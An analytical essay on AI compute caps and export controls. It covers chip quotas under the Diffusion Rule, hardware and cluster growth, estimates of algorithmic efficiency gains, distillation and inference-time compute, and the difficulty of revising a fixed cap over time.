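Diverted chips are much harder to estimate. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy 240,000 H100s, nearly five times a country quota under the Diffusion Rule. This is a rough conversion of purchases, and it doesn't show how many chips, if any, went to forbidden buyers. Downing reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Such prices suggest that illegal trade exists and that supply is short, but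 they don't show how many chips are traded.

Each diverted chip makes the country it left appear to have more computing power than it does, and the country it reached appear to have less. A regulator who corrects only the first error may make things worse, because the first country then has room under the cap to import a replacement.

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops delays the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If that rate holds, the rule would have to stop a little over half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The share stopped depends on how BIS interprets the recommender exemption, how many licences it grants and how many chips leak through intermediaries. Uncertainty about that share accounts for about half the spread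 in the model's results.

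## How newer hardware changes a fixed cap

BIS set its country quota for three years, and Nvidia planned several new chips for that period. In February 2025, Harithas calculated that a quota of 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 B200s, 13,200 GB300s, or only about 6,400 of the chips he expected by 2027. He based the 2027 figure on the GB300 and about two years of growth, using an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance doubles every 1.9 years. He concluded that caps which look generous quickly become more restrictive and leave countries with less compute.

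### Fewer chips, the same processing power

Fewer chips can provide the same compute if each chip is more powerful. A GB300 has 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, so 13,200 GB300s and 50,000 H100s both come to about 790 million TPP. Harithas counted the chips correctly, but the lower count doesn't have to mean less compute. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the source of his chip figures, more accurately describes a quota in TPP as freezing a country's available compute in time. Having fewer chips even helps with a large training run, because the operator has fewer machines to connect.

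A cap written as a number of chips has the opposite effect, since it permits more processing power with each generation.

| Chip | Chips permitted by a cap of 790 million TPP | H100-equivalents permitted by a cap of 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 21,900 | 114,000 |
| GB300 | 13,200 | 190,000 |
| Harithas's 2027 chip | 6,400 | 392,000 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 5,600 | 442,000 |

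If the "50,000 advanced GPUs" in the White House fact sheet had been the legal limit, a country could have nearly quadrupled its allowed computing power by ordering GB300s.

Harithas's forecast was slightly too cautious. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, from Tom's Hardware, lists Nvidia's Rubin for the end of 2026, with a 4-bit speed of 35 quadrillion operations per second for training and 50 quadrillion for running models. The table uses the training speed. At the speed for running models, the quota would cover only about 3,950 Rubins.

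Newer chips can still give developers who train at 16 bits less speed under the quota, because BIS counts 4-bit speed. On preliminary figures, a full quota of Rubin chips would give them less than half the 16-bit speed of a quota of H100s. A quota of B200s, which are also newer than H100s, would not cause this loss.

### A falling share of the frontier

What does shrink is the holder's compute relative to the leaders'. In March 2025, the largest known AI cluster was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, and the country quota equalled a quarter of it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of these leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval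 of 2.4 to 2.7. If this continued:

share after *t* years = 25% ÷ 2.5^*t*

The share would be 10 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after two.

Owners achieved this growth by using 1.6 times as many chips each year and chips that were 1.6 times as fast. Setting the cap as a number of chips would therefore have adjusted only for the faster chips. A holder that kept replacing its 50,000 chips with the newest ones would match the leaders' speed per chip, but its share would still fall to about 10 per cent in two years because the leaders kept adding chips.

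Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres, mostly by estimating their power from satellite images and permits. The next table compares the country quota with the largest data centre at several dates.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Country quota as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 50% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, expanded | 200,000 | 25% |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 13% |
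| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 7% |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 4.5% |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 1.4% |

The quota equalled half the computing power of the largest site when BIS published the rule, and a quarter about a month later, before exporters had to comply. In late November 2026 Colossus 2 was still the largest site, with 1.112 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.019 million. Epoch AI expects nobody to build a meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, so in March 2027 the quota should equal about 4.5 per cent of the largest site, close to the 4 per cent implied by the older trend.

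The agreement is partly luck. Since August 2024 the record has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, a rate that would have cut the share to 2.3 per cent in two years. When Epoch AI varied its uncertain data in 1,000 simulations, most of the resulting growth factors were between 2.3 and 5.1 a year. The share can also stay the same for a year and then drop by two thirds when one builder finishes a site.

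The percentages also depend on the unit used to compare chips. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, which makes a GB300 equal to about 2.5 H100s, rather than 3.8 as in TPP. If a site with 1.112 million H100-equivalents consisted entirely of GB300s, the quota would equal 3 per cent of the site's TPP instead of 4.5. The owner of a huge site may also split it among many jobs, so a capped country's computing power could be closer to that of the largest actual training run than the table suggests.

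BIS's rising ceilings for approved companies would have kept pace much better. From early 2025 until the end of 2026, a company at its ceiling would have had roughly a fifth to a quarter as much computing power as the largest site. But BIS set one ceiling for all of 2027, and Cedar Rapids would reduce that proportion to 9 per cent.

A full quota would have been only a third of one per cent of the global stock of AI hardware, which exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, Nvidia would produce one country's three-year quota every 19 hours.

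### Cheaper chips bring more holders to their caps

Few buyers could have afforded a full quota in 2025. Harithas put its price at about 1.25 billion dollars, or 25,000 dollars per H100. But Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9 times a year while their performance grew 2.5 times, so the cost of a given amount of processing power fell by 24 per cent a year. Performance per watt improved 1.34 times a year, which cuts the power needed for a fixed amount of compute by about a quarter annually. If both trends continue, a buyer in 2030 will be able to fill the same cap for about 320 million dollars, using less than a quarter of the electricity needed in 2025.

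Current prices suggest the cost is falling at least that fast. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly 40,000 dollars and its 4-bit speed at 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, or 54,000 TPP. A country could fill its quota with about 14,600 of them for 585 million dollars. Part of the saving comes from counting 4-bit speed. If the chips were rated by their 16-bit speed, filling the quota would cost nearer 880 million dollars. Neither total includes buildings or networks.

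A regulator may expect most holders to stay far below a cap because they can't afford to fill it. As prices fall, more of them fill it, and total compute under the system rises even though no limit has changed. This matters most for per-buyer limits. BIS's small-order exemption allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year, which cost over 40 million dollars at Harithas's price. The same TPP in B300s costs about 20 million, so more companies and universities can afford it. MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored partly because few individuals could pay 500,000 dollars for 16. If prices fell at the same rate, the equivalent compute would cost about 130,000 dollars five years later.

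Lower power use also makes a full quota easier to hide, because GB300s draw about 18 megawatts instead of the H100s' 35.

### Which chips a full quota rewards

A buyer with room under its cap looks for the most computing power per dollar. Once the cap limits its purchases, it looks for the most useful work per unit of TPP instead.

Buying the newest chips is one way to get more from a quota. Choosing GB300s over H100s saves 17 megawatts, worth about 15 million dollars a year at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, but that is little compared with the price of the chips. The smaller grid connection is a stronger reason to buy them. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle to larger clusters, and a site with a limited connection can open sooner if it needs half as much power.

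Improving hardware also gives buyers a reason to wait if the regulator counts shipments. A country that fills its quota with H100s in the first year can't free up room by scrapping them, while one that waits gets more efficient chips for the same TPP. Waiting also has a drawback, because the whole quota is worth less relative to the frontier each year. Counting the installed base avoids this dilemma because the country can scrap old chips and replace them.

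Buyers can also look for strengths that TPP does not measure, such as memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has a TPP of only 8,000 but reads its memory at 4,000 GB per second. An international cap of 790 million TPP on chips from every supplier would permit almost 99,000 of them, with a combined bandwidth of 395,000 TB per second. The same cap would permit H100s with a combined bandwidth of 167,000 TB per second, or GB300s with 105,000. For a country that mainly wants to serve users, Huawei's weaker chip could therefore be the best use of the cap, if the country could house that many and get the software to work.

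### Two judgements of the falling share

A falling share may look convenient to a regulator who wants to keep holders behind, because the gap widens without any new decision. The falling share would also have given companies a stronger reason to join BIS's approval system, as BIS intended.

A fixed cap doesn't keep a holder at a constant distance behind the leader. If clusters grow 2.5 times a year, a holder with half the leader's compute is about nine months behind in hardware, and one with 4.5 per cent is about three years and five months behind. At 3.3 times a year, the first lag is seven months and the second is two years and seven months. BIS had chosen a 12-month lag for approved companies. Countries outside that system would have started less than 12 months behind the frontier and ended much further behind.

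Harithas thought the widening gap would be dangerous for the US. He expected governments to see that they were falling behind by design and to look for other suppliers. He recommended revising the quota every year, partly to reassure them. In his view, the system could last only while compliance cost less than switching, other hardware remained inefficient, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected. Chips bought from a Chinese supplier would also not have counted against the quota, because BIS counted only exports under its own licences.

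### Chips from other suppliers

Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia, but its output is still small. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s in TPP, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might remain at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

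*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It says that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, since a hundred times 880,000 is almost four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

The tighter a cap is, the smaller a rival supplier can be and still undermine it. Huawei is small compared with Nvidia, but its 2026 output equals nearly 18 country quotas, so exporting a tenth of it would give one country a full extra quota and a second country most of one.

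At the 20,000 dollars Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, though, a second quota's worth of processing power would cost the buyer about 2 billion dollars, 3.4 times what it would cost in B300s. Memory bandwidth costs about the same from Huawei as from Nvidia, so the extra cost may be smaller for serving users than for training. Electricity would add to the cost. Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent, based on the 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with older Ascend chips has 2.1 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The software is also a drawback, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

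Buyers will accept these costs when they have to, as they have in China. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent to 678,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* says DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips and Alibaba is using its own. But China has a government determined to build a domestic chip industry, and most countries in BIS's middle group have nothing comparable.

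Those countries would have to import chips, and Huawei has few to sell them. In June 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported on possible expansion there. Three months later, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for full international expansion. It supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong.

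Malaysia may become one of them. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Malaysia was seriously evaluating Huawei hardware for a $494 million project to gain more control over national data. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) adds that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. At the assumed price of the newer 950DT, the whole budget would buy about 25,000 chips, with a combined TPP equal to a quarter of a country quota. A cap can't explain Malaysia's interest, because BIS wasn't enforcing one. The project's stated purpose suggests that some governments would want a non-American supplier even if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they needed.

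How much Huawei can export depends largely on the severity of China's chip shortage, which US policy both eases and worsens. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Those chips ease the shortage and could free some of Huawei's Ascend chips for export. But the Remote Access Rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which increases demand for Ascends in China and leaves fewer for countries such as Malaysia.

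## How better training methods weaken a fixed cap

A country that stopped buying chips could still train a better model every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though better training data may contribute as much as better algorithms. None of this progress counts toward a TPP cap, and much of it is published in papers that both capped and uncapped developers can read.

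### Effective compute

Effective compute measures better methods in the same unit as extra hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × g^*t*

Physical compute is the number of operations the holder performs, *t* is the number of years since the base year, and *g* is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. If *g* is 3, a run of 10^26 operations produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 a year earlier, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. For any *g* above 1, that compute halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* months.

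MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates two rates of progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can train. Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. For frontier progress, they have to guess how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with them.

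A regulator trying to keep a known dangerous capability out of a holder's reach needs the catch-up rate. That rate may well be the higher one, because latecomers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the pioneer's model.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected scores for how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's errors from its number of weights, amount of training data and date. In their preferred version, the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a g of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Later writers usually round the 2.7 to 3.

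This figure is now mostly of historical interest because its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, has since become much more important.

Extending the data to newer models is difficult because most tests soon become too easy to tell good models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on it. To separate methods from compute, they assumed:

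capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, then g = e^(Δb ÷ k). They found that Δb was 0.297 and k was 0.168, which makes g about 6.

The weak point is k, because estimating it required models that differed in size but not in method. Only three families qualified, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The original LLaMA family implies a gain of 5 a year, LLaMA 2 implies 4, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. With statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, g rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

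MIRI's estimate is higher still and uses a simpler method. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, MIRI finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line through those models shows how fast the training compute needed for that score fell. MIRI repeats this for scores at five-point intervals, using models from 2023 to 2025, and finds a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

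The average depends heavily on a few steep lines. At a score of 45, the required compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, though nobody had invented a vastly better method in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the average to 44-fold a year but leaves the median at 16-fold, according to the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

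One critic in that discussion called the method unreliable, yet forecast that the compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall 13-fold over the following year, so the practical disagreement was smaller than it first appeared. The critic expected the scores to exaggerate the true gain, however, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He found uncertainty ranges stretching from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He also accepted the serious criticism that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

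Some recent sources give figures near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) cites a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 from a study of falling AI prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including the 8.4-month halving time and a nine-month halving time for image recognition.

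A regulator who assumes 3 therefore agrees with credible sources, but the best data behind that number are old and leave out post-training. For a capability that somebody has already reached, 10 is easier to defend. It would be sensible to test any cap against 3, 10 and 20.

### What happens to a cap of 50,000 chips

The next table applies several values of g to a holder with 50,000 H100s. The third column gives how many H100s the holder would have needed to get the same results with the original methods. The last column assumes a 90-day training run at 40 per cent utilisation.

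| Yearly gain (g) | Required compute halves every | Worth of 50,000 H100s after three years | Time until they can train a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.35 million | 20 months |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 10.8 million | 13 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 50 million | 10 months |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 205 million | 8 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 10.8 billion | 5.5 months |

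If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, then after three years a fixed cap allows as much as a cap 27 times as high would have allowed at the start. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it allows as much as a cap 216 times as high. Even at the slower rate, a cap meant to prevent a model that takes 10^27 operations would fail in less than two years.

The three-year result for a gain of 60 isn't believable. It would make 50,000 chips equivalent to about 700 times the world's stock of AI hardware in January 2026. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 4.6 × 10^20 three years later, which a single H100 can perform in two weeks. Epoch AI points out that almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so even a gain of 10 a year implies a million-fold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. A gain of 60 a year would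 imply an improvement of about 47 billion-fold over the same period.

A rate like 60 can still hold for the first months after someone reaches a capability, because the first model to get there often uses far more compute than necessary and the next few developers remove the obvious waste. Later savings are probably harder to find, so a regulator should take the 5.5 months in the bottom row more seriously than the 10.8 billion chips.

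Slower rates of improvement would also make a cap ineffective if they continued for long enough. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, one H100 could do the work that takes 50,000 today in a little under five years. If it improved threefold a year, that would take about ten years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects governance by compute to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

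### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same error rate. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

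That older design was the LSTM. After 2017 developers replaced it with the transformer, which almost all current language models use. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that size, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer improved efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, whose benefit also depends on scale, added a factor of 3.7. With everything else included, efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.1 each year.

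Notable training runs grew about fourfold a year over that period, and each increase made the transformer's advantage larger. Much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions may have been developers using two inventions at ever larger sizes. A capped holder can't keep enlarging its runs, and it already uses transformers. The improvements that work equally well at any size added up to only about 2.6-fold over the 11 years, or 9 per cent a year. At that rate, 50,000 chips would do the work of 65,000 after three years, instead of 1.35 million.

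But 9 per cent is almost certainly too low for current methods. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures are a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left out post-training. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more convincing explanation than scale.

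A comparison by MIRI supports the same conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. Both are transformers, and the newer model had the smaller training run, so growing scale can't explain the reduction in compute.

The scale effect therefore probably explains more of the progress before 2023 than after. It is still a good reason to doubt that a holder with a small, fixed stock will gain as much from each new method as the largest developers do.

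### Wider access and a surviving lead

An absolute limit can fail even while the leading developers stay ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that occur together. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which also helps developers with large budgets. Both effects result from a combination of better methods and cheaper hardware. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021.

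If a leader has L chips, a capped holder has H, and both use the same methods, their effective compute stands in this ratio:

(L × g^*t*) ÷ (H × g^*t*) = L ÷ H

Better methods cancel out, so they don't change the holder's relative position. But they raise both totals, and sooner or later the holder passes any fixed level. It does so some time after the leader:

delay in years = ln(L ÷ H) ÷ ln g

L is the leader's stock when it first reaches the capability. In July 2026, the US country quota equalled 4.5 per cent of the largest site, so the leader had 22 times as much compute. This gives a delay of 34 months at an annual gain of 3, 21 months at a gain of 6, and 9 months at a gain of 60. Faster progress does not change the ratio, but it reduces the time available to build defences.

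Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the developers with the most compute and then to spread. The leaders could use that time to prepare, for instance by using their better models to find software vulnerabilities before others exploit them with weaker models. In other fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model doesn't help. The lead can also disappear where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has added almost nothing since. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, a developer that reaches it later will have a model as dangerous at that task as the leader's.

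Real developers don't share all their methods, although the formula assumes they do. Leading developers can lengthen the delay by keeping discoveries secret. They can also end it by publishing a model's weights, because anyone with a few servers can then run the model.

Models with published weights offer a rough test of how long a lead lasts. Grok 4 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched that score 82 days later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the DeepSeek model 3.8 × 10^24, so Grok 4 used about 130 times as much compute. If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, the formula predicts a delay of 25 months, but the actual delay was under three months.

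Part of this mismatch comes from the choice of models. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level, and later models may do better on tests than in real work. The comparison also leaves out leading models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate. If one of those reached 65 before Grok 4, DeepSeek was more than 82 days behind.

By then, OpenAI had also released GPT-5, in August, which Ho and colleagues place above Grok 4 by about three months of frontier progress. The leaders therefore kept a relative lead, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, but it looks much shorter than the difference in compute suggests. One pair of models can't establish a typical lag, but it does show that a regulator shouldn't assume a 130-fold difference in training compute provides years of safety.

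### Capability from less training compute

GPT-5 also shows how loosely training compute and capability can be connected. Epoch AI judged that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Yet on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's normal progress at the frontier. With the average k of 0.168, achieving that improvement through compute alone would have required 28 times as much of it.

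Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4. That implies roughly 10^26 operations, which a country with a full quota of H100s could have performed in 58 days. That country would still have lacked OpenAI's data, staff and earlier models, and the compute for the experiments before the final run.

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of training raised the first reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

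Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so it learns from worked examples instead of raw text. An early demonstration, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. Because someone has to train the larger model first, distillation helps a capped holder catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Distillation also inflates estimates of catch-up progress, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute.

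A leading company can make distillation harder by controlling who uses its models. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Such controls don't work on models whose weights are already public.

Public weights also make fine-tuning possible. Suppose a company spends 10^26 operations training a model and publishes the weights. A capped holder with 50,000 H100s can add 10^24 operations of specialised training in about 14 hours. It then has a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, although it performed only 1 per cent of them. A cap on its hardware doesn't count the rest, because the other company performed them. Epoch AI cites a study that rated individual post-training improvements as equivalent to 5 to 30 times the original training compute.

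*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds two techniques from the literature on evading training thresholds. A developer can build a model partly from components of existing ones, or expand a smaller model into a larger one. Either way, the new training run starts from the results of an earlier one.

Developers can also make up for less training by using more computing during inference, when the finished model is run. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and pick the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations when a model answers straight away may require only 10^24 with enough extra computing during inference. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

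Here a cap on chips works better than a threshold for training runs, because inference uses the same chips. If a model writes ten times as many tokens for each answer, a country under the cap can answer only a tenth as many questions. In a mild case of this from MIRI's Qwen comparison, the newer model took much less compute to train but costs more to use because it writes many more tokens.

Cheaper inference gradually offsets that cost. The study of AI prices found that the price of achieving a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, the researchers attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. At that rate, a quota of H100s that can serve 1.3 million conversations at once could, a year later, serve 3.9 million with a model of the same quality.

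The limit on inference also matters little to an attacker who needs only a few answers. MIRI cites research in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

### Whether caps slow algorithmic progress

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might slow the invention of the better methods that weaken it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence of this. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in those models or their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

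Many of the innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight GPUs of the time. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

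Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a cap. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The US country quota was more than 6,000 times larger than his eight-chip cap. MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so at least about half of these innovations could have been developed on unmonitored clusters.

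The requirements are growing, however. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, that number rose 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow research, but a country with 50,000 H100s could still run 50 such projects at once.

The study's gaps mostly make research appear to need less compute than it does. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett counted only the work that introduced each idea, not later tests at larger sizes. He also had no access to the internal research of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers with fewer chips would probably design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

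A more basic problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, so losing half of them could remove nearly all of the benefit or almost none. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, which was one of the innovations that needed the least compute to develop. This supports Barnett's conclusion about invention.

Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because small experiments can be a poor guide to whether an invention is worth using at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small experiments but enormous in large runs, so researchers who could afford only small runs might not have recognised its value. Epoch AI quotes one of the people who trained GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas work at small scale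 and then fail at large scale.

They and Barnett can both be right, depending on who is under the cap. If the cap covers only one country, large experiments continue elsewhere, and the capped country can read about the results. A worldwide cap would remove those experiments. Researchers would still invent new methods, but they would have more trouble finding out which ones work in large models.

Even then, progress would continue on small clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could enforce this by tracking the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. That would become much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

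## Revising a cap after it is set

Larger clusters and better training methods change what a fixed cap does, so whoever sets one will eventually want to revise it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the cap's aim. Suppose the cap starts at 50,000 H100s. If leading clusters grow 2.5-fold each year, a regulator who wants to preserve the holder's share of the frontier has to raise the cap at the same rate, to 125,000 after the first year. A regulator who wants to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the cap has to fall to about 16,700 after the first year.

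| Years since the cap was set | Cap that preserves the share | Cap that blocks the capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 125,000 | 16,700 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 312,500 | 5,600 | 56 |
| 3 | 781,000 | 1,850 | 422 |

A cap still at 50,000 after three years is about 16 times too low for the first purpose and 27 times too high for the second. Compromising between the two aims hardly helps, because the path midway between the caps they require (on a logarithmic scale) falls by only 9 per cent a year, which leaves officials with something close to the original fixed cap.

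Raising a cap is easy, since holders can just buy more chips. If the cap is lowered, a holder at the 50,000-chip limit has to give up 33,300 chips in the first year. An export authority can refuse new licences, but it has no simple way to recall chips that have already been exported, and a cap that counts shipments can't fall below the number already shipped. A regulator could limit running time instead. The budget of 108 million chip-hours, which allows one 90-day run on 50,000 H100s, would fall to 36 million after a year, and the holder would keep its chips but leave many of them idle. This requires meters or inspectors, as well as a legal power that the regulator should obtain before anyone buys the chips.

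### Schedules and formulas

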